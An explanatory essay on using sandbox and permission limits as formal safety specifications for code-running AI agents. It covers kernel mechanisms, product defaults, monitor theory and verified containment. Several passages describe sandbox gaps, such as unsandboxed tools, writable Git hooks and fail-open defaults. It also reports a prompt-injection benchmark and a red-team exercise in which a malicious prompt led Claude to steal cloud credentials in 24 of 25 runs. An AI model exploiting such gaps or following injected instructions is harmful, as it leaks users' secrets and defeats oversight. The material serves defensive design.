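# Sandbox and Permission Limits as a Safety Specification for AI Agents That Run Code

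## What does it mean to define an agent's safety by what its code may touch?

An AI agent that runs code is a language model working in a loop. The model issues a command, the computer runs it and returns the result, and the model issues the next command. People use such agents mostly to write and repair software. Because the agent works on a real machine, with real files and often a network connection, developers usually run the commands in a sandbox, an environment that enforces limits on what a program can read, change or contact. These limits are set by a permission policy, a written list of the files, hosts and privileges the program may use.

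A permission policy can serve as a definition of safety. Under that definition, a run is safe if every operation in it stayed within the policy, and unsafe otherwise. The definition is narrow, but a computer can check it without anyone judging what the operations were for.

### From a command to a system call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. The program builds a prompt around the user's request and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop may go through hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message.

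The tool that matters most here is the shell, a program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs. In Codex its definition has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit, and little else. That is enough for the model to start nearly anything installed on the machine, including a program it wrote a minute earlier. The closing message is often the less important product. As Bolin points out, the primary output of a software agent is in many cases the code it has written or edited. (Output, from here on, means whatever a person or another system takes from the sandbox for use: code, files, configuration, figures or text.)

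A command has no effect until a process, or running program, acts on it. On a modern operating system, a process ordinarily can't reach the disk or network hardware directly. It has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual's *intro(2)* page defines a system call as an entry point into the kernel and describes how one works. A library function copies the arguments and a number identifying the call into the processor registers that the kernel reads. The processor then switches into kernel mode, and the kernel carries out the request. If the call fails, the process usually gets back a negative error number. So when an agent's script saves a file, the kernel receives a request to open a certain path for writing, in the same form whether the script was written in Python or C.

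This makes the system call a natural place to put a rule. *Ostia*, a paper by Tal Garfinkel and colleagues on sandbox design, notes that a fairly simple mechanism between an application and the system call interface can regulate access to all sensitive resources, including the file system and the network.

A rule at this level takes the form of an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of a run. Write the run down as a trace, the ordered record of the operations performed in it:

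e₁, e₂, …, eₙ

where each e is one system call with its arguments and the identity of the process that made it. An invariant is then a predicate I such that I(eᵢ) is true for every i from 1 to n. A single false case breaks it. Nothing in the definition refers to the model's reasoning or intentions, so two agents with opposite aims that make the same calls get the same verdict.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why security engineers find it unsatisfying to get the same behaviour by training the model never to write outside a certain directory. Training gives only a statistical guarantee, whose strength depends on the inputs and the context. If a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. They argue that computer security has progressed by stating invariants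 clearly and enforcing them with largely deterministic mechanisms. Codex's prompt describes its sandbox, including the folders the agent may write to, so that the model can plan around the limits, but the sandbox has to hold even if the model ignores that description.

### Confinement and least privilege

The idea is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on his own data. Designers already knew how to run an untrusted program in a controlled environment that kept it from touching files it had no right to. Lampson's confinement problem was how to stop the service from passing on data that the customer had legitimately given it.

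Lampson lists several ways a service could leak a customer's data. A service that has memory can keep the data and return it when its owner next calls, or it can write the data to a file that its owner later collects. In the last leak on his list, the service varies its ratio of computing to input and output, so that another program on the same machine can read a message from the system's performance. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since it rules out even calls to the supervisor, the kernel of its day. He instead let a confined program call other programs as long as each is also confined or is trusted by the customer.

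He also mentioned that the service could injure its customer if it did "not perform as advertised", but he set this problem aside. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, though he observed that the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, without anyone having to predict which error will occur.

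Two other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder apply directly to writing permission policies. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means basing access on permission rather than exclusion, which today is called an allowlist: the system refuses everything not on the list. The argument for an allowlist is that omissions are easier to notice. A missing entry soon stops a legitimate program from working, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden items may never be noticed, because everything still runs in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, particularly those that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

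Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check that list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent starts with only a task of a sentence or two and composes a series of programs as it goes, so there is no app or app developer to supply such a list. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a project on GitLab, a website for managing code. The least-privilege policy would allow the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else on the site. That policy would no longer fit if the user next asked for a summary of the same issue. They say that deriving the right policy from the wording of a task is an open research problem. A person can avoid the problem by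 writing a fixed policy before the run, but that policy will fit the task less closely.

### World model, specification, verifier

Most of what people would like to require of an AI system is not about file paths. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general design for systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, and it has these parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
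- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a proof, or something weaker such as a bound on the probability of failure.

The qualification "relative to the world model" matters because a flawless proof about an inaccurate model gives no assurance about the actual world. Dalrymple and colleagues write that without a world model, a verifier can only handle specifications that relate inputs to outputs, whereas people often want to constrain how inputs relate to outcomes. For a self-driving car, a verifier could check without a world model that the controller never issues a steering command above a certain angle, but it would need one to check that the car never injures a pedestrian. Their sketch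 of such a model includes other road users, the layout of the surroundings, the weather and the time of day.

However, the paper's definition only requires the world model to cover all potential future effects *relevant to the safety specification*, so how much detail is adequate depends on what the specification mentions. If it refers only to file writes, connections and privileges, the model can be an account of the operating system that gives the machine's next state from its present state and a system call. It doesn't need to include pedestrians or weather. The paper's scale of specifications runs from none at all (level 0) to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts (level 7). Sandbox rules seem to belong at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are relatively easy to express formally.

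Under this definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. It is doubtful that a list of writable directories could do this, and there is dispute over how much of human affairs any world model can represent.

These rules are also attractive because their terms are already symbols. To apply a rule about pedestrians, by contrast, a car must first classify a patch of brightness values from its camera as a person or not, and it can get this wrong even if the rule is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues treat object detection as the sort of task whose correctness may be difficult to formalise, although they add that engineers can still formalise safety for the vehicle as a whole.

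The machine itself identifies a file by its path, so checking the path, once the kernel has followed any links in it, checks the file the rule is about. User identities are even simpler to check. According to the Linux manual, each process has user and group IDs that are integers, so testing whether a process has become the administrator is largely a matter of comparing numbers. A rule about what an agent's process may do doesn't need to establish which person is behind a given number. Saltzer and Schroeder leave that to a separate mechanism, user authentication, which has to be designed with suspicion of both the user and the communication line.

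Host names are the least straightforward of these. The call that opens a connection takes an address, as the Linux manual's *connect* (2020) page shows, so the kernel does not receive the name that a person would put in a policy. Another component has to match the name to the address, but this is still a lookup from one symbol to another and requires no sensor.

### An invented example: the infusion pump

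The following case is invented. A hospital's engineering team maintains a small program, `dose.py`, for an infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The program takes the prescribed dose (in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute), the patient's weight in kilograms and the concentration of the drug (in micrograms per millilitre). It returns the pump rate in millilitres per hour:

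rate = dose × weight × 60 / concentration

For a dose of 5, a weight of 70 and a concentration of 2,000, the rate is 10.5 millilitres per hour. The program has a fault: it crashes when someone enters a weight with a decimal point. An engineer gives the job of repairing it to an agent whose only tool is a shell. The agent's workspace, the directory in which it is allowed to write, is `/work/pump`. Before the run the engineer fixes three invariants, and nobody changes them while it lasts. For every event e in the trace:

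- **Workspace:** writes(e) ⇒ path(e) ∈ `/work/pump`
- **Network:** ¬connects(e)
- **Privilege:** priv(e) ⊆ priv(start)

Here "writes" covers creating, changing, renaming and deleting a file, and path(e) is the file's location after the kernel has followed any links. Renaming involves two locations, and both must be in the workspace. "Connects" is true of any call that opens a connection to another machine or sends data to one. The last predicate compares the privileges a process holds just after e with those the agent's first command started with. A process may give up privileges, but it may never hold one outside that initial set. The specification requires all three conditions to hold for every event in the run.

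None of these predicates restricts reading, because the program could not run without Python's own libraries, which lie outside the workspace. A real policy would probably also block access to passwords and patient records. The network predicate applies to the commands that the agent runs, not to the program that runs the loop. If the model is on a company's server, as it normally is with Codex, the loop has to send each prompt there over the network, including whatever text earlier commands printed. The restriction to a single tool also matters, because an agent with a separate email tool could satisfy all three predicates in its shell and still send mail. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

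In a typical run, the agent might print `dose.py` and see that it converts the weight to a whole number in a way that fails on "70.5". It rewrites that line, adds a file of tests and runs them. The trace contains many reads, which no predicate covers, and several writes, all below `/work/pump`. The tests run as a new process with the same user ID and privileges as before. The agent doesn't try to download a testing library. If it had, the network predicate would have been false for that call, no matter how useful the library was. The tests pass, the agent reports that it has fixed the fault, and the engineer copies the new `dose.py` out of the workspace.

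In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the specification here is three lines long. The world model describes which system calls change which files, connections and privileges. The verifier is whatever can establish that every predicate is true of every event in every run of the agent.

The first sandboxes to work this way had a modest aim. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues described one for the programs that the Netscape browser started to process data from the network. It intercepted their system calls and filtered out the dangerous ones. Eric Brewer, who worked on it, described the goal to his students as "safety not correctness", meaning that the program can be broken but cannot hurt anything as a result (*Secure Environment, Java Security*, 1998). A helper application did its work inside the sandbox and was finished when the user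 closed it, whereas the pump program does its work elsewhere, after the sandbox is gone. If somebody proved that all three invariants held at every step of the agent's run, what would that imply about the hospital's later use of the program?

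## How are file, network and privilege limits written and enforced?

Nobody can prove anything about the three invariants in the pump example unless some part of the engineer's machine blocks the operations that would break them. Several components control what happens to an agent's command, some by examining its text and others by monitoring what the running program does.

### One command, from request to verdict

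Suppose an engineer has switched on the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model has just written a file of tests and is about to run it.

1. The model returns a tool call with the text `python3 test_dose.py`. It has no further part in the decision.
2. The Claude Code process compares the call with its permission rules. A guide from the University of Vermont gives the order: first the rules that deny, then those that require a question to the user, then those that allow.
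3. Beyond these rules, the decision depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user approves most commands in Manual mode. In auto mode, which is where recent versions normally start, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead.
4. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox, unless the command matches a list of exclusions in the user's settings. As Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains, the limits also apply to every process that the command starts.
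5. The kernel rules on each system call. If Python opens a file under `/work/pump` for writing, the call succeeds. If it tries the same in the engineer's documents folder, the call fails with an error.
6. If the program tries to reach a host on the network, there is no direct route. The connection has to go through a proxy, a program on the same machine that relays network traffic, and the proxy checks the host against a list.

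Steps 2 and 3 depend largely on the text of the command, which here shows very little about what will run. The command is `python3 test_dose.py` whatever the file contains, and the agent wrote the file a minute ago. The kernel and the proxy act on the program's operations, so they can stop a forbidden write even if nobody has read the file.

At step 4, the component that makes the choice is outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command with no sandbox. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that Codex starts every command in its sandbox. Users can approve exceptions there too.

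### How the operating system refuses an operation

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. The agent's program generates a profile of what a command may do, and the system applies it to the command and all its descendant processes. To change the policy, the program only has to generate a different profile.

Linux has several mechanisms for enforcing these limits, including seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp filters system calls by their number and argument values, so it can refuse every call that opens a network connection. When a program opens a file, however, the argument is only the memory address of the path's text. A seccomp filter can't read the text at that address, so it can't tell a write to `/work/pump` from a write anywhere else. With Landlock, which can make this distinction, a process gives up access to parts of the file tree, and neither it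 nor its descendants can get that access back. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described Codex as using Landlock for files and seccomp for the network.

Codex now uses bubblewrap together with seccomp and keeps Landlock as a fallback. Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file tree, in which the workspace is writable and other directories are read-only or absent. Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that some systems restrict. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex may have to use the fallback on those systems, and it refuses to run under a policy that the fallback can't enforce.

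Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex, so Wiesen's team built one using security identifiers (SIDs), which Windows ties permissions to. Codex creates a SID that belongs to no actual user and gives it write access to the workspace, except for a few protected directories. It then launches each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges, and this type makes Windows check every write twice. The user must have permission to write to the file, and so must at least one SID on a restricted list in the token. A command normally can't write to the user's own documents, because the user has permission but no SID on the list does.

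Network access was harder to limit. The first version of the Windows sandbox set environment variables (named values that a process passes to the programs it starts) that sent common networking tools to a dead address. Programs that ignored the variables or opened their own connections could still reach the network, and Wiesen calls this protection "only advisory". Windows Firewall can block such traffic, but it can't apply a rule to a SID that exists only on a token's restricted list. The current version therefore creates two local user accounts to run commands under, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. This means setup needs administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

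### Checking host names

A firewall rule of this kind is enough if the policy is "no network". A policy that permits some hosts by name also needs a proxy, because the kernel filters traffic only by address. The sandbox blocks all network access except through the proxy. The program sends the proxy requests that name a host, and the proxy looks up the address. In Codex's rules, `example.com` matches only that host, and `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains. A deny entry overrides an allow entry, and if the list has no allow entries, the proxy blocks all such requests.

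The owner of a permitted domain name could point it at a machine inside the user's network, so Codex by default also blocks names that resolve to local or private addresses.

A host list limits which hosts a program can reach, but it doesn't ensure that those hosts are trustworthy or control what the program does there. Anthropic used to regard its list as a filter on destinations, but now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function the host offers. A proxy can also inspect the request itself. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy in the web version of Claude Code that handles all traffic for Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent sends changes only to the branch the user configured. It also holds the real login credential and adds it after the request leaves the sandbox, so programs inside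 never have access to it.

### Separate kernels

Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap all leave the agent's programs running on the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape the sandbox. gVisor reduces this risk by putting another program between the agent's programs and the kernel. This program handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. Files in this sandbox last for one session, and the code has no access to the user's machine.

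A virtual machine isolates code further because it has its own kernel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in one. The only host folders visible inside the virtual machine are one the user chooses to share and a settings folder. Login credentials stay in the host's keychain. Anthropic chose this design partly because Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to be able to judge a shell command.

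This isolation has drawbacks. A virtual machine takes longer to start, and the security software that companies run on their employees' computers can't monitor activity inside it. At first the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes with a similar split. Claude Code or Codex runs as usual, but each of its commands runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows.

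### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Few users are likely to write a policy from scratch, so the defaults matter a good deal. The Codex entries describe the built-in workspace profile, based on OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (18 November 2026) and OpenAI's reference pages. The Claude Code entries follow Anthropic's documentation from December 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
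| Writes | Workspace and system temporary directories | Working directory, a per-user temporary directory, and directories the user has added |
| Reads | Nearly everything the user can read | Most of the machine, including credential files |
| Network | Off | No direct route; the list of allowed hosts starts empty, and the permission mode decides about other hosts |
| Environment variables | Permission profiles have no setting for them | Commands inherit them, including any secrets |
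| Protected paths | `.git` and `.codex` are read-only | A set of protected paths stays closed to writing |
| On by default | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, the limits in the Claude Code column apply only when someone has turned the sandbox on. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows.

The protected paths are inside the directory where the agent works. The `.git` directory can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, and the `.codex` directory contains Codex's configuration. If an agent could edit these files, it could arrange for code to run later outside the sandbox, or change the settings for the next session. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls: network limits, a block on writes outside the workspace, and a block on writes to configuration files,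 wherever they are. The guidance doesn't cover harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility.

Both products leave reading almost unrestricted. OpenAI's reason is that compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across the machine, so confining reads to the workspace would break many ordinary jobs. OpenAI accepts that files containing passwords or access keys may remain readable as a result. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace too, but does not require it.

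Because the agent can read so many files, the network limit has to protect the user's secrets. Anthropic argues that file and network limits each fail without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read. If the agent can write to any file, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

### What runs outside the Claude Code sandbox

The sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules of step 2 instead. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore does not stop the built-in Read tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages.

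Several other programs run with the user's full access:

- hooks, which are here commands that the user has set to run at certain points in a session
- local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software through a common protocol
- plugin monitors, language servers and small helper commands
- mods, which run their own code inside Claude Code

Commands that the user types into a session also usually run without a sandbox, and the model can ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes in a comparison of the options that covering all of this requires running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

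This makes it hard to tell from a settings file which limits always hold. For example, a rule against writing outside the workspace may hold for every shell command while the session can still write there by other means.

### A policy for the infusion pump

The agent in the pump example has only a shell, so the engineer can avoid that problem. In Codex's notation, a policy for the job could look like this:

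```toml
default_permissions = "pump"

[permissions.pump.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"/work/pump" = "write"
"/work/pump/.codex" = "read"

[permissions.pump.network]
enabled = false
```

The first line selects the profile. The line `"/work/pump" = "write"` closely matches the workspace predicate, writes(e) ⇒ path(e) ∈ `/work/pump`, because "write" in Codex also covers creating, renaming and deleting, and Codex grants no access to paths that the profile doesn't mention. The `.codex` line blocks some writes that the predicate would permit. The invariant still holds, because a policy can be stricter than the condition it enforces.

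`enabled = false` corresponds to ¬connects(e). The `:minimal` line has no corresponding predicate. It lets the command read the system files that common tools need, such as Python's libraries, and leaves the rest of the disk unreadable. This partly protects passwords and patient records, which the three invariants left unprotected.

A Codex profile contains only file and network rules, so it has no line for the privilege predicate, priv(e) ⊆ priv(start). The enforcement mechanism has to enforce that predicate itself. On Linux, bubblewrap sets the kernel's `no_new_privs` flag, which prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting another program. On Windows, the restricted token limits the process and its descendants.

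Even this short policy leaves room for mistakes. One is to substitute the built-in workspace profile, which also allows writes to temporary directories, although the workspace predicate forbids them. The enforcing software must also follow links before it checks a path. Anthropic warns that otherwise a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it.

Patterns are less exact than paths. A Codex user can write `"**/*.env" = "deny"` to hide files that typically contain secrets. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how many directory levels it searches. A matching file below that limit seems to keep whatever access the broader rules give it.

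### Choosing the policy

The pump policy was easy to write because someone had already described the job completely. If the tests turn out to need a temporary directory or a library in the engineer's home folder, they will fail, and the engineer will have to widen the policy or rewrite the tests.

Nobody can determine in advance what access agents in general will need. Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer, the native sandbox in Windows, for this reason. It suits apps whose access needs are known beforehand, whereas Codex starts shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the model picks. OpenAI advises users to choose the narrowest profile that still lets the task complete, but that is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what the task will require.

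People write part of the policy during the run. The configuration OpenAI published for its own staff's use of Codex allows a list of expected hosts, blocks another list, and requires approval for unfamiliar hosts. Anthropic says Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new host, or passes the question to a classifier in auto mode. Both arrangements let work continue, but they also mean that an invariant such as "no connection to an unlisted host" refers to a list that may grow while the agent works, and the person extending it is usually considering a single blocked command.

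Permissions also tend to outlast their purpose. In its guidance, NVIDIA rejects "allow-once / run-many", where one approval covers all later uses, and recommends a fresh approval for each action that would break the isolation. It also recommends managing each sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets don't accumulate there. On Windows, Codex records its write access in the permissions of the directories themselves, and Wiesen reports that changing them can be slow. In a Codex profile, an organisation and a user can each add directories, and all of them are writable whenever the profile is active, so a directory added for last month's project stays on the list until somebody removes it.

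Credentials are the easiest permissions to put a time limit on. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes giving the agent a token that only proves its identity. The agent exchanges it for a short-lived access token, and the operator can invalidate the identity token when the job is done. But many services don't support such tokens. For these, Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes, proposes that a proxy outside the sandbox add the secret to each request, so the agent never holds the secret and it doesn't have to be taken back when the job ends.

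A policy also needs a rule for when the sandbox is unavailable. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without a sandbox if a required component was missing or the platform was unsupported. An administrator could change a setting to make this a hard failure. Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected policy, which is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Running commands with only a warning lets the user keep working, but leaves every invariant in the policy unenforced for the rest of the session.

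### Why the limits have to be outside the model

Anthropic's results suggest that relying on the model's own judgement, instead of policies that are awkward to write, works most of the time but fails more often when attackers can adapt and keep trying. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that Claude Opus 4.7 read. They succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times.

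In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt designed to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic explains that its defences inside the model depend on what the user intends. The user had supplied this instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. It concluded that only limits in the environment could have stopped the theft. A network limit would block the upload whatever the user intended, and a file limit would keep the credentials out of Claude's reach.

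These 25 runs used one prompt in one company's exercise, so they don't give a general failure rate. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that rate, because a network block works the same way whether or not the user has been fooled.

Claude Code's default settings would have provided only part of that protection. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and even then the credential files stay readable. The outside server would not be on the list of allowed hosts, but in Manual mode Claude Code would prompt the user to allow or deny it, and this user already believed the request was legitimate. An administrator can prevent such an approval by setting a boundary that nobody can waive during the session. The first version of Cowork had such a boundary because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no component outside it could grant an exception.

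## What can be proved about these limits?

The kernel and the proxy both check an operation just before it takes effect. Both are execution monitors, mechanisms that watch a program's operations and stop the program before it breaks a rule. The three invariants for the infusion pump suit a monitor well because one forbidden operation is enough to break any of them. Many other reasonable rules don't, and there is a theorem about which rules a monitor can't enforce.

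### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out what an execution monitor can do. Execution monitors include security kernels, firewalls and most other security mechanisms built into operating systems and hardware. Such a monitor has access only to the program's operations so far. It has no information about what the program will do next or would have done with different input.

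Suppose a policy comes with a test, ok(t), which is true or false of a trace t. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each trace on its own. A program satisfies it exactly when ok(t) is true of every trace t the program can produce. The monitor has a single trace to go on, so it can't apply a test that needs others.
2. A violation is final. If ok(p) is false of a finite trace p, it is false of every longer trace that begins with p. The program might stop right after p, so the monitor can't wait for later operations to put things right.
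3. A violation shows up at some finite point. If ok(t) is false, then ok(p) is already false for some finite prefix (beginning) p of t. A monitor that needed an infinite trace to reach a verdict would never stop anything.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, and an execution monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property in this sense need not prevent harm. For example, "the agent never creates a file whose name contains a q" is a safety property.

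"No write outside `/work/pump`" is a safety property because the first write outside the directory violates it and nothing later can undo the violation. "The tests eventually pass" is not a safety property, because any finite trace without a passing test could still be followed by one. So a monitor can keep the agent inside its workspace but can't make it finish the job. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than serving that customer, but the seller can still do nothing.

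Monitors that run together enforce all of their policies at once, so it is sound to limit files with Landlock and the network with seccomp. A monitor for a strict policy also enforces every looser policy that the strict one implies. This is the general reason why making `.codex` read-only did not break the workspace invariant. In the extreme case, a policy that forbids every run enforces every safety property, but it is useless.

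Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first attempted violation, whereas the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code usually return an error and let the program continue. Schneider also considered monitors that can do this and found that they can enforce the same set of policies.

### A rule that depends on history

Some safety properties require the monitor to remember something. Take the rule "no network send after reading a secret file". Neither operation is forbidden in itself, only the order. Schneider writes such rules as automata, and this one needs two states:

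```
      any operation except                      any operation except
     reading the secret file                       a network send
             +----+                                     +--+
             |    v                                     |  v
start --> ( NOT READ ) --- reads the secret file ---> ( READ )
```

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and follows one arrow for each operation. If the current state has no arrow for the next operation, the monitor stops the program. Suppose an agent with network access downloads a testing library, opens a file of patient records and then tries to download a second library. The automaton stays in NOT READ after the first download. Opening the records moves it to READ, which has no arrow for a network send, so the monitor stops the program before it can send the request for the second library.

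The diagram is exact only if its labels are exact. Schneider points out that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and whoever writes the rule has to count every one as a send. Lampson's service that signals through its ratio of computing to input and output would leak indefinitely without leaving the READ state unless the rule counted that signal as a send. The monitor must also receive every relevant operation, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's record of the current state.

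### Why information flow is different

A hospital probably wants the rule "nothing about the patients gets out" rather than "no sending after reading". No execution monitor can enforce exactly the first rule.

An information-flow policy fails Schneider's requirement that a policy judge each trace on its own, because it compares the traces a program could produce. Suppose a file holds either "yes" or "no", and a program reads it and sends the message "yes". If the program copied the file into the message, the recipient learns what the file holds, but if it would have sent "yes" either way, the recipient learns nothing. The trace is identical in both cases (one read, then one send containing "yes"), so a test applied to that trace alone can't separate them.

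He also notes that removing runs can create a leak. If the program instead picks its message at random, all four combinations of file and message can occur, and the message reveals nothing about the file. Removing the two runs in which the message differs from the file leaves only runs in which the message is a copy of the secret. By contrast, removing runs never breaks a safety property.

Monitors that are said to prevent leaks avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter rule that implies there is no leak. The two-state automaton is such a rule, because if no message can leave after the secret is read, no message can carry the secret. But the monitor also blocks the second library, which had nothing to do with the patients.

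### Operations a monitor can observe but not prevent

A rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but not every safety property can be enforced. For example, the rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation happens at a finite point and can't be undone. But the rule is broken by the passage of time, which a monitor can't prevent.

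Schneider had noticed the difficulty. In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built it into the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that are only observable. They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can refuse the login, so the policy is enforceable.
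- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. After a request and three ticks of the clock the run still complies. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor has no way to refuse a tick.

Their definition of a safety property therefore requires every violating trace to have a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant and that does not end in an action the monitor can observe but not prevent. They prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it has this property, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one. Unlike Schneider's conditions, which could only rule policies out, these also guarantee that a monitor exists. An algorithm can decide whether a policy written as a finite automaton is enforceable and, if it is, construct the monitor. No algorithm can decide this for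 every policy written as a pushdown automaton, which has an unbounded stack as memory.

The distinction applies to permission lists that grow during a run. Basin and colleagues give administrative actions, such as assigning permissions to a user, as an example of something most monitors can observe but not control. Similarly, when a user approves a new host halfway through a job, the proxy can observe the change but not control it. The proxy can enforce "no connection to a host that is not on the current list" because it controls the connection, but it can't enforce "the list never grows" because a person outside the sandbox makes that change.

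A monitor that can only refuse operations cannot enforce a deadline, such as a rule that the agent must delete a copy of the patient records within ten minutes. Basin and colleagues mention stronger designs, by Ligatti and others, in which the monitor can also insert actions. A sandbox that deleted the copy itself would be one such design.

### Proving a guarantee for any model at all

These theorems concern what a monitor could enforce if it worked correctly. A real monitor is software and may have faults, so whether anyone can prove that it works correctly is a separate question. For an agent, the proof has to hold even though nobody can predict the next command.

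Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, deal with the unpredictability by making no assumptions about the model. They verify the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns the model's reply into an action and carries it out. They write the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a procedure with no body. Dafny must then allow for the procedure returning any value of the action type, which verification engineers call "havoc". Even a model that is badly trained, hostile or far more capable than today's can only return values that the proof covers.

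The rule they prove is a predicate on single steps:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the framework's state before the step, a is the action the model requested, e is the boundary event the framework emits, and s′ is the state afterwards. A boundary event is an operation that affects something outside the agent, such as a file write or a network request. If the framework blocks an action, e is an event with no effect. The workspace rule for the pump would make Π false whenever e is a write to a path outside `/work/pump`.

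Proving Π directly for a working framework would be laborious, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of it. An abstract model contains little beyond the safety rules. A second, more detailed model follows how the framework operates. Write m for a state of the abstract model, f for one of its events and Πₘ for its version of the policy. The detailed model *refines* the abstract one if there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events such that:

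- (R1) the starting states match, so R(m₀, s₀) holds;
- (R2) if R(m, s) holds and the detailed model can go from s to s′ on action a, emitting e, then the abstract model can go from m to some m′ on the same action, emitting some f, with R(m′, s′) and Q(f, e);
- (R3) for two steps matched in this way, Πₘ(m, a, f, m′) implies Π(s, a, e, s′).

The soundness theorem further assumes that Πₘ holds at every step of every trace of the abstract model, whatever actions arrive. It follows that Π holds at every step of every run of the detailed model, however actions are chosen.

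The proof is by induction on the number of steps. By R1, the two models start in matching states. Suppose they still match after i steps, and the agent asks for action aᵢ. The detailed model takes its step. By R2, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and end in a matching state, so the models match after i + 1 steps. This gives a complete abstract trace with exactly the actions the agent chose. Πₘ holds at each step of that trace by assumption, so R3 implies that Π holds at each step of the detailed trace.

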